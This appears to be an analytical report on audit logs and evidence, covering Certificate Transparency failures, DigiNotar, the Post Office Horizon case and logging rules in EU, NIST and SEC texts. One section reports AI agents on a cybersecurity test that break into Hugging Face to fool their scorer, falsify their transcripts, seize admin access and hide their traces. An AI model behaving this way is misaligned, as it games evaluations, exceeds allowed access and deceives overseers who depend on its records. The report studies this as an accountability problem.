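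Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the knowledge of the domains' owners, who included Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found more suspicious certificates in the public logs within minutes. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. According to Mozilla, Symantec issued such test certificates from 2009 to 2015.

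Symantec's first audit missed more than 99% of the certificates the company eventually disclosed, even though Symantec had access to all its own records. The company may have searched badly or misunderstood what it was looking for, so the omissions don't necessarily mean it hid the certificates. Google had only the public records, but it could use them to test the audit's result without Symantec's cooperation.

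The logs were far from complete in 2015 because Chrome required logging only for Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority checks the applicant's identity more thoroughly. Sleevi says logging the other types would have given much more insight and might have exposed the problem sooner. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. It also asked for an outside audit of whether Symantec adequately protected its internal audit logs from modification or deletion.

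Logging of test certificates has since become stricter. DigiCert (2026), another large authority, announced that from June 2026 it would log all its public website certificates, including tests. It cited Chrome's rules for the authorities it trusts.

### Certificates for 1.1.1.1

The network company Cloudflare runs a public service that translates website names into internet addresses. Devices connect to the service at its own address, 1.1.1.1, so its certificate has to contain that address. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone could have found them in the public logs, but Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) dates the first public report to 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after Fina issued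 the first one.

Even then, the warning took two more days to reach the right people. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports submitted through its program for security researchers. They began to investigate on 3 September after a message to a public mailing list. Zhang (2025) noted in *Incident Report* the same day that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina revoked them the next morning. It had revoked the other nine before the first public report, some within minutes of issuing them.

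Cloudflare is about as well placed as any firm to notice such a certificate, because it runs public logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. But the monitor didn't send alerts for certificates that contained an IP address. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review every alert by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters, so it had left alerts off for some of its own domains.

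Once evidence of a violation is in a log that outsiders can read, the violation can be detected, but somebody still has to read the entry, recognise the problem and alert a person who can act. Google did all of this within four days after Symantec issued a certificate for google.com, but it took a year and a half for anyone to do the same for the first of Fina's certificates. The cryptography was essentially the same in both cases, and the difference was whether someone was looking for that kind of certificate.

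Fina's certificates might never have been detectable, because most programs that look up internet addresses don't require SCTs. A program that trusted Fina would have accepted an unlogged certificate. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but the default lists of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare calls the detection lucky because these programs don't require SCTs, and recommends that they start.

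Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, but it could not verify what happened to the keys, and it probably would not have seen an attack on the path between a user and 1.1.1.1. The logs show what Fina signed, but not whether the keys were destroyed or the certificates were used in an attack.

### A flipped bit and a stolen key

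The logs themselves also fail, sometimes permanently. On 30 June 2021, an independent monitor called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, and computed their root hash. It didn't match the root in the log's signed checkpoint. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, who runs the monitor, describes how he tracked down the cause:

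1. He found that the hash of entry 65,562,066 wasn't in the log's Merkle tree.
2. DigiCert reported that one bit had changed before it signed the checkpoint.
3. Ayer computed the correct hash of the entry and flipped each of its bits in turn, until he got a hash that was in the tree.

A single wrong bit suggests a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, because replacing a certificate would have required a completely different hash. Google's monitoring had also detected the problem. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, writes that there was no evidence of fault by DigiCert.

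DigiCert still couldn't repair the log. It had the correct certificate, but the published root depended on the wrong hash, and finding another certificate with that hash was infeasible. Signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have produced two contradictory checkpoints, which is what a split view from a dishonest operator looks like. In a message to the policy mailing list, Andrew Ayer contrasted this with an earlier fault in the Nimbus 2018 log, where the tree was sound and the operator only had to correct the entries it was sending out to match the tree.

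In 2023 a flipped bit had a different effect on another DigiCert log, Nessie 2024. It damaged the public key in an entry before the log hashed the entry, so the entry was wrong but its proofs were still valid. The error was visible only because the key didn't match the one in the draft certificate the authority had submitted. Here too, DigiCert couldn't correct the entry without contradicting checkpoints it had already signed.

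An outsider's copy of a log can make repair possible if the log's tree is sound. *Oak 2022*, an incident report from March 2022, describes corrupted data in a log run by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority. A scan found 3,483 entries that seemed to be out of order. Comparison with Google's copy showed that 370 of them were corrupted, and the copy supplied the correct data for all 370.

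The proofs did not help when intruders broke into DigiCert's Log Server 2 on 2 May 2020. The intruders used a flaw in Salt, a server management program, to gain access to the key the log used to sign its SCTs. Rowley (2020) reported the break-in for DigiCert the next day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. Because the intruders were openly running other services on the machines, he thought they hadn't noticed the key, but he had no proof that they hadn't copied it.

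With that key, a thief could sign SCTs for certificates that were never in the log, and browsers could not tell those SCTs from real ones. Rowley therefore looked for the last checkpoint from before the break-in and advised distrusting everything after it. Earlier entries were safe as long as others had copies of that checkpoint.

Chrome didn't follow his advice on the date. It retired the log, so every certificate needed at least one SCT from a log still in good standing. But it still counted SCTs that the retired log had issued in about the first day after the break-in towards the required total. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explains that an earlier date would have broken valid certificates without protecting anyone, since a sound log had also promised to publish each of them. Removing the log altogether would have made millions of certificates stop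 working.

O'Brien adds that Chrome can't distinguish accidents from deliberate misbehaviour, so it treats nearly every failure as deliberate. Chrome can do this because each certificate is in several logs. Ayer counts seven failed logs before Yeti 2022, none of which affected the public.

### Promises that logs didn't keep

Because an SCT is only a promise, a log can return one and then never publish the certificate. An inclusion proof can't reveal the omission unless someone requests one for that certificate. Chrome therefore checks whether logs contain certificates for which it has seen SCTs, much as PeerReview's witnesses check a node's log against its authenticators. In March 2025, these checks found that a significant number of certificates were missing from two DigiCert logs, Wyvern 2025h1 and Sphinx 2025h1, after more than a week of technical trouble. Chrome retired both logs the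 following month (DeBlasio, 2025, *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*).

Chrome requires every log to be available 99% of the time and completely correct, according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025). Google's monitoring software checks availability, inclusion and consistency, and Google's security engineers take turns handling the alerts, which they aim to respond to within 24 hours. Alerts about mistakes in a log therefore reach people whose job is to deal with them, unlike the alerts about 1.1.1.1.

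### Logs made of small files

Certificate logs have become expensive to run. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its older logs, which followed Laurie and colleagues' 2013 specification, cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services. Each covered only six months of certificates and still filled a database of 7 to 10 terabytes. Monitors that tried to download everything could overload the database, so Let's Encrypt had to limit their speed, which slowed the search for unauthorised certificates.

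A newer design stores the log as tiles, small files that each contain 256 certificates or 256 hashes from one level of the Merkle tree. A monitor downloads the tiles it needs and computes the proofs itself. Full tiles never change, so ordinary web servers and caches can deliver them cheaply. The log also returns the SCT only after adding the certificate. This takes slightly longer, but it prevents the log from promising to add a certificate and then failing to do so, which had led browsers to drop other logs.

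*Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) limits the delay before publication in these logs to one minute. A fraudulent certificate must therefore appear in the log within a minute of the log's promise to include it, instead of the traditional 24 hours. As the 1.1.1.1 case shows, it can take far longer for anyone to act.

At first, Chrome required at least one SCT from an older log in case the new software failed. By November 2025 it had approved tile-based logs from three operators, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the requirement. Google's current policy no longer includes it. Older logs are being phased out but haven't disappeared. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only tile-based logs, but Google's own log for certificates expiring in the first half of 2026 used the older interface, according to Cloudflare's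 *Certificate Transparency for Google 'Argon2026h1' log*.

When an old log closes, it may be unclear who will keep its contents. In *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, a developer complained that some logs were so slow to download that nobody could copy them between the announcement and the shutdown. DigiCert postponed closing its logs for the second half of 2025 and raised its download speed limit. Google has shut down its own copies of other operators' logs, and *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) directs readers to the Internet Archive for old ones. An archive preserves a log's history, but a copy made after the log closes cannot be used to repair it while it is running.

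Witness signing is still much less common than tiles. Chrome's policy is based on the number of SCTs and operators, and doesn't require witness signatures on checkpoints. Certificate Transparency relies instead on monitors comparing what they receive, and on the difficulty of corrupting logs from two operators at once. The draft by Benjamin and colleagues would include outside signatures in certificates. Sigsum, a small public log for signatures outside the certificate system, already lets users require signatures from a chosen number of witnesses.

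### Software packages and messaging keys

Other public logs use the same kind of tree but differ in who has a reason to look at the entries:

| System | Who writes the entries | Who checks them | What forces use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Log operators, when an authority submits a certificate | Monitors, site owners and browser makers | Browsers refuse certificates without SCTs |
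| Go checksum database | Google, when someone first requests a package version | The Go software on each programmer's machine | The software rejects a download with the wrong hash |
| Sigstore's Rekor | Rekor's operators, when someone signs software | Verification tools, and signers who look for misuse of their names | Verification tools can reject unlogged signatures |
| Key transparency | The messaging provider | Users' apps, and sometimes an outside auditor | The provider's own app makes the check |

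Programmers who use the Go language download packages of code from many sources. Go's checksum database, run by Google, records one hash for each public version of a package. When a programmer first downloads a version, the Go software automatically looks up the hash and checks an inclusion proof. It also stores the latest checkpoint and checks that later ones extend it. An author therefore can't quietly send one user different code under the same version number. The log doesn't help if the code was malicious when Google first recorded it, and firms usually exempt their private packages because a lookup would reveal the packages' names.

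Sigstore lets developers sign software under an existing identity, such as an email account, and Rekor records the signatures. If a thief signs software with a stolen account, the account's owner can notice the entry, but only by watching for it, much as Cloudflare had to watch for certificates. The requirement to log is also enforced only where somebody verifies signatures before installing software, and many people never do.

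A messaging provider that gave Alice a false encryption key for Bob could read what she sends him. Key transparency is meant to expose this. The provider commits to a directory of everyone's keys, and Alice's app checks that the key it received for Bob is in it. Bob's phone can check that the directory lists his real key. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage both have such systems, and Cloudflare, as an outside auditor, checks and signs updates to WhatsApp's directory. However, the provider also writes the app, so users depend on the provider to make the app check honestly. In Certificate Transparency, by contrast, the browser makers are mostly separate from the authorities they hold to account.

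### What a private audit log can borrow

Rejecting anything unlogged is the practice that transfers best to private logs. The firm with the email agent could have its mail gateway reject any email that lacks receipts from two outside logs. Each receipt would cover a hash of the recipient, attachment and permission, and the gateway would recompute that hash from the email itself before delivery. The agent could then send an unlogged email only by bypassing the gateway.

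This is effective against the agent, but the firm could still order its gateway to let an email through. A regulator who suspects the firm would want the recipient's mail server to refuse emails without receipts, as a visitor's browser does with websites. Browser makers could impose their rule because hardly any website can do without Chrome's users. Email recipients have no comparable reason to refuse emails, so somebody else, perhaps a large customer or a regulator, would have to insist on receipts.

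Making entries public would work less well for the firm, because it can't publish its clients' names and attachments. If it publishes only hashes, outsiders can verify that entries have only been added to the log, but they can't recognise a wrong recipient. A possible compromise, borrowed from key transparency, is to let each person read only the entries that concern her. A client could ask for every entry about her own files, and the labels in Crosby and Wallach's tree would let her check that the firm hadn't withheld any labelled entry. If the log showed her quarterly report going to a press address, she would probably recognise the problem faster than an auditor.

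Even so, a private log has few readers. At least two independent monitors noticed the fault in Yeti 2022 on the day of the first alert or soon after, but an auditor who visits once a year could take a year to find a similar fault. A firm can pay someone to read its log continuously, but Cloudflare's experience suggests that the firm also has to test its alerts, for example by planting a harmless violation and seeing whether anyone responds.

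The firm would also need more than one log. Chrome could retire Yeti 2022 because each certificate had promises from other logs, but a firm with only one log couldn't discard it after a bit flipped. It would have to explain a permanent mismatch to auditors, who couldn't tell from the mismatch alone whether it was an accident. If another operator kept a second log, auditors could check the damaged entry against a copy the firm hadn't stored.

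## Investigations that relied on records kept by the party investigated

In three well-documented cases, investigators needed records held by the party they were investigating: a Dutch certificate authority in 2011, the British Post Office and its computer supplier from 1999 onwards, and OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. These cases show that the problem occurs and how much damage it can do, but not how common it is, because few people write about investigations in which a firm's own log proved accurate, and a forgery that fools everyone goes unreported.

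### DigiNotar's missing certificates

In the summer of 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar's servers to sign certificates for other organizations' websites, including Google's. The break-in later prompted Certificate Transparency. The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated, and the title page of its interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists DigiNotar as the customer.

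DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the same servers that issued its certificates. The intruder compromised all eight of those servers and could therefore change the logs. Fox-IT found evidence of tampering, and Network Computing quotes Fox-IT's finding that someone had deleted parts of the log files that would have revealed more about how the false signatures were made. Fox-IT concluded that the remaining entries allowed only tentative observations about what the intruder did, and that the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing.

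Some of the remaining records were still useful. The investigators dated the first attempt to create a false certificate to 2 July and the first success to 10 July. According to SecurityWeek, logs recovered from a web server listed 12 internal and 21 suspicious external systems that had connected to the intruder's scripts. These entries deserve more trust than a log that shows no intrusion, because they incriminate the intruder.

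The investigators could not establish how many certificates the intruder had made. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* gives an interim count of 531, for 344 domain names. But Fox-IT found several servers with certificate serial numbers that were missing from DigiNotar's official records. One of those servers issued certificates for the Dutch government. A missing number suggests that the server signed a certificate but does not show which website it was for. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* reports that some false certificates may never have been identified.

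A browser can block a certificate by its serial number only if the number is known. On 30 August, Chrome's developers listed 247 DigiNotar serial numbers to block, fewer than half of the 531 false certificates that Fox-IT counted a week later. By then the browser makers had begun to withdraw trust from DigiNotar as a whole, which also affected its honest customers.

The evidence that exposed the fraud came from outside DigiNotar. Chrome had extra checks for Gmail that did not rely on DigiNotar's assurances. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a user in Iran wrote on a forum on 27 or 28 August that Chrome had warned him about a certificate, and DigiNotar revoked the false google.com certificate on 29 August. The revocation came seven weeks after the intruder's first success.

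iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that about 300,000 internet addresses had made requests involving that certificate, nearly all of them in Iran. IEEE Spectrum instead writes of some 300,000 compromised Gmail accounts, but several people can share one address and one person can use several, so the number of victims is uncertain.

DigiNotar went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not promptly reporting the attack to customers or the authorities. Dutch lawyers went back to fax and post for work they had been doing online, and the government extended the tax deadline.

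Copying the logs promptly to a separate machine would have made it easier to work out which certificates to revoke. It might not have prevented the eavesdropping, because someone would have had to read the copy in July, and DigiNotar lacked even basic anti-virus protection. The intruder also controlled the certificate-signing software and might have found a way to sign without creating a log entry.

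### Shortfalls in the Post Office's Horizon system

From 1999, the Post Office, a state-owned company, installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran the branches. They regularly counted their cash and stock and compared the totals with Horizon's figures. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually demanded the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

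Fujitsu supplied Horizon and kept its transaction records under contract to the Post Office. In many prosecutions of sub-postmasters, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and Fujitsu held the main evidence. A sub-postmaster could keep receipts and print reports, but the reports came from the system she was disputing, and she had no access to Fujitsu's full audit records.

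In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust", and that software faults had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Some inserted transactions would have looked as if someone in the branch had made them.

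The judgment dealt with the system in general and did not decide what caused each claimant's losses. No one could compile a full list of the remote changes. Until 2015, Fujitsu's logs of its most powerful user accounts recorded when someone logged on and off, but not what that person did in between.

Much of the decisive evidence came from Fujitsu's log of known errors and its engineers' support tickets, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, also testified about remote changes, and no outside record settled the case. The engineers had written their tickets to get faults fixed, long before the lawsuit, and had no obvious reason to invent problems in their employer's product. An investigated party's own records can therefore be strong evidence against it, provided a court can force it to disclose them.

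In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it because the prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data and had no independent evidence of a real loss. It upheld the other three because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases.

More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved Horizon, and many others paid money they didn't owe. The first volume of Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry report, published in July 2025, describes bankruptcies, illness and at least 13 suicides that families attributed to the affair.

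A hash chain would have solved only part of the problem in the Horizon prosecutions. If sub-postmasters had held daily checkpoints of their branches' records, they could have shown that a later remote edit had changed those records. Checkpoints wouldn't have helped if Horizon had originally recorded the wrong balance because of a fault. A bank's records could confirm a card withdrawal, but nobody outside the branch counted the cash in the till. Even with a better log, the Post Office might have brought the same prosecutions, because it often relied on Horizon's totals without obtaining the detailed audit records that already existed.

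### Whose logs survived the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that a group of AI agents had broken into its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described much of what the agents did but could not identify the model that powered them. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data.

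The evidence was spread across several sets of records:

| Record | Who held it | Who could have changed it | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and possibly the agents on machines they controlled | Didn't identify the model or its operator |
| The agents' logs on an outside machine | A machine that another company's customer had rented | The agents, which had full control of it | Hugging Face retrieved only some of them |
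| Transcripts of the agents' runs | OpenAI | OpenAI, and in places the agents | Most lack small parts, and some contain false entries |
| The agents' messages to one another | OpenAI | OpenAI, and probably the agents by 19 July | Omits messages sent by other routes |

The second row confirms a second-hand claim that only some of the agents' logs could be retrieved. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* attributes the claim to Brian Kuan, who had his own logging tool to promote. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's own summary, which says that the company retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the outside machine while stopping the intrusion.

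Hugging Face matched those logs with its platform's and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its first announcement had described a "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. In its later account, the company counted only the actions it could recover. Kuan's claim doesn't apply to OpenAI, which had far more extensive records of the same agents.

The two companies were able to establish who was responsible from their separate records. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company had written the other's records, so coincidence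 or an error in one log could hardly explain all these matches.

The records were less useful for establishing why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which used the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. That conclusion is better supported because it draws on records that Hugging Face didn't have, but it still depends on how accurately the written reasoning reflects the agents' motives.

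### What the outside investigators could not check

Two of these three investigators came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI supplied all the transcripts and messages that Wijk and colleagues analysed. The investigators could ask for more, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

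The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. To test its coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

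Zhao recommends this kind of matching, but OpenAI supplied both sets of records. The test would catch a transcript that was missing while its messages remained, but not an event that was missing from both sets. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had withheld or edited transcripts, and OpenAI's assurance that they were unredacted may well be true. OpenAI also published facts that reflect badly on it, including warnings that it failed to act on. But an outsider can't confirm from these two sets of records that they are complete.

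The agents were a second possible source of changes. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and many looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, show an action or result that differs from what happened. Wijk and colleagues found only false entries that were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones, which would be harder to detect. In the laboratory experiments on agents' records, researchers made changes on purpose and measured how often readers missed them. Here the agents made the changes, so nobody has a complete list of them to measure against.

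The message board raises a similar doubt. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators found that agents had earlier tried and failed to delete messages, and thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy in an important way. But they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this. If an outside party had recorded a checkpoint of the board on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether entries made before then had changed afterwards.

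Less is known about what the agents wrote before July. OpenAI says that on 5 July it took an earlier, compromised version of the same system offline and preserved its storage. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the switch to a fresh version on 6 July erased the messages on the earlier board. Both statements can be true if the new system started empty while OpenAI kept the old storage. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

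Most of the transcripts were also extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no instance of it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Ghanem and Al-Bander's worry about an auditor built on the audited model applies here, although people checked some of the work and chose what to investigate.

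The public can check even less. In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces. Ticong (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. For commercial reasons, OpenAI limited the outside investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions it gave the agents and contains no code, while Hugging Face's includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

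According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had removed traces of their activity, though the firm could not establish whether the agents intended to conceal it.

Better logs would have spared the investigators some of these doubts, but might not have prevented the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI closed the route it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. The agents started a new message board the next day, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week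 after the attack ended.

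## What laws and standards require of logs

In all three investigations, the party under investigation or its supplier had decided what to log, how long to keep it and who could edit it. Laws and standards can take some of those decisions away by requiring a system to record events, or by requiring somebody to keep the records, restrict access to them, make alterations detectable or give a copy to an outside party.

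These laws and standards are not equally binding. The EU AI Act binds firms that provide or use certain AI systems in the EU. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) binds broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. US federal agencies must apply NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53, and other organisations can adopt it by choice or by contract. Two documents about AI agents, the working-group draft on agent identity draft-ietf-wimse-aims (which Zhao calls AIMS) and Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals and bind nobody.

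| Requirement | Provision | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Record events | EU AI Act, Article 12(1) | High-risk AI systems must allow automatic recording throughout their lifetime |
| | SP 800-53, AU-10 | Evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions |
| Keep records | EU AI Act, Article 19(1) | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| | EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers do the same |
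| | SEC Rule 17a-4(f)(2)(v) | Broker-dealers have a backup system or equivalent redundancy |
| Restrict access | SP 800-53, AU-9(a) | Protection of logs and logging tools against unauthorised access, modification and deletion |
| Prevent alteration | SEC Rule 17a-4(f)(2)(i)(B) | Write-once storage |
| Make alteration detectable | SEC Rule 17a-4(f)(2)(i)(A) | An audit trail that can recreate the original record, as an alternative to write-once storage |
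| | SP 800-53, AU-9(b) | An alert to people the organisation names |
| | SP 800-53, AU-9(3) | Cryptographic protection, for high-impact systems |
| | AIMS, section 11 | Tamper-evident audit records |
| Store a copy elsewhere | SP 800-53, AU-9(2) | A physically separate system, which may belong to the same organisation |
| | SEC Rule 17a-4(i) | A third party that holds a firm's records must promise regulators access |

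None of these provisions requires an operator to give an outsider even a hash of its log. Sharif recommends storing the final hash of each session in a separate append-only system, but the operator could run that system too.

### Automatic recording under the EU AI Act

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or is part of certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A firm's ordinary email agent would probably not be high-risk.

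Article 12 lists purposes that the logs must serve, including spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. As Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. It also doesn't specify who must write the records, so a log written entirely by the agent's own harness could satisfy it.

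Article 19(1) requires providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, which use the system. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If an agent runs on the provider's servers and the deployer gets no copy of the logs, the deployer has no logs to keep, and an auditor has only the provider's copy to examine.

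Six months is also short compared with how long disputes can take. Sub-postmasters were still contesting Horizon's figures in court nearly twenty years after the Post Office installed it. Both articles require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, but the firm that keeps the log is the first to judge whether it does.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Sharif wrote before the postponement and gives the earlier date of August 2026. He also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12(1).

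*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an opinion piece on Futurium, a forum that the European Commission hosts, argues for a much stronger reading. Its author sells no product but promotes his own open tool for signed receipts. He imagines a dispute eighteen months after the event and asks why anyone should believe the operator's record of its own behaviour. He concludes that the Act requires records that a stranger can check without the operator's help. Article 12 contains no such requirement, although it would be a sensible one. His receipts carry sequence numbers, which expose a lost receipt but not an action that never got one.

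Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that hasn't been adopted, covers logging along with transparency and human oversight. In September 2026, Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting guidance on logging. A firm that follows the European draft today gets no legal presumption of compliance. That presumption applies only after the standard is adopted and the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

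### Controls for US federal systems

AU-9 is the main SP 800-53 control on protecting logs. As given in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, it requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert certain people if it detects any. According to Open Security Architecture, the alert requirement is new in the current fifth revision.

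AU-9 is of limited use to an outside auditor because it covers only "unauthorised" access and changes to logs. An organisation that authorises its own administrator to edit a log hasn't breached that part of the control. The alert that AU-9 requires also goes to people the organisation has chosen, who may be the people the auditor suspects.

Stronger measures are add-ons called enhancements. Agencies grade their systems as low, moderate or high impact by how much harm a failure would do. Cryptographic protection of logs is standard only for high-impact systems, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 HIGH AU-9(3)*. Storage on a physically separate system is also standard only for high-impact systems. Write-once hardware, the first enhancement in the catalogue, is optional.

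AU-10 deals with people who later deny what they did. The text in STIGViewer's *Non-repudiation* requires an organisation to have "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed actions the organisation has specified. Its options include digital signatures and digital message receipts. A receipt is better evidence for an audit because the recipient makes it. AU-10 applies to fewer systems than AU-9. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025) apply AU-9 at all three levels but AU-10 only at the high level.

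An AI agent fits the phrase "a process acting on behalf of an individual" quite well, but a signature from the agent's key would show only that the agent's software acted, not that a person approved anything.

NIST's 2006 guide to managing logs, SP 800-92, gives advice rather than requirements. It suggests, for example, computing a digest of each archived log file and storing the digest securely.

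### Why the SEC accepted an alternative to write-once storage

Before 2023, a US broker-dealer that kept its records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, usually called write once, read many (WORM) storage. Firms first used optical disks, and the SEC later accepted software that blocks changes to a record for as long as the firm has to keep it.

The SEC amended Rule 17a-4 in October 2022, and broker-dealers had to comply by May 2023. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a firm may now use an ordinary system instead, provided that it maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail with:

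1. every change to a record and every deletion,
2. the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it,
3. the identity of the individual responsible, if there was one, and
4. whatever else the firm needs to authenticate the record and recreate the original.

If a clerk changes a trade from 100 shares to 1,000, the original record stays unchanged in WORM storage and the firm saves the new version separately. With an audit trail, the firm can overwrite the record, but the system must log the change and be able to reproduce the original.

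The SEC gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2022). Firms worked in business systems that they updated all day, and copied records into WORM storage only to satisfy the rule. The copies were static snapshots and hard to search. Firms usually answered regulators' requests from the business system, and SEC staff seldom asked for the WORM version, so the rule made firms pay for a second system that was hardly used.

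The SEC mentioned one exception, which is that its staff would ask for the WORM copy if they suspected that somebody had altered a record. This is when an auditor most needs one. A firm that switches to an audit trail still needs a backup, but it may no longer have a frozen copy to compare with the live record. An administrator who can change both the record and its audit trail could make the system reproduce a false original. The SEC says that the alternative was designed to protect records as well as WORM does. That seems right for everyday edits but is less clear for a dishonest administrator, because the rule doesn't require firms to seal the audit trail or publish a checkpoint of it.

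Several trade associations wanted the SEC to go further and require only "appropriate systems and controls", as the US futures regulator had done in 2017. The SEC refused because it wanted a result that it could test. An examiner can pick a record that has changed and ask for the original, but has no comparable test of whether a firm's controls are appropriate. Commissioner Hester Peirce preferred the looser rule. FTF News quotes her fear that "audit trail is to 2022 what WORM was to 1997", meaning a technology that would become outdated while the rule still required it. The SEC has the better argument, since its rule specifies what a system must be able to produce and leaves the method to the firm.

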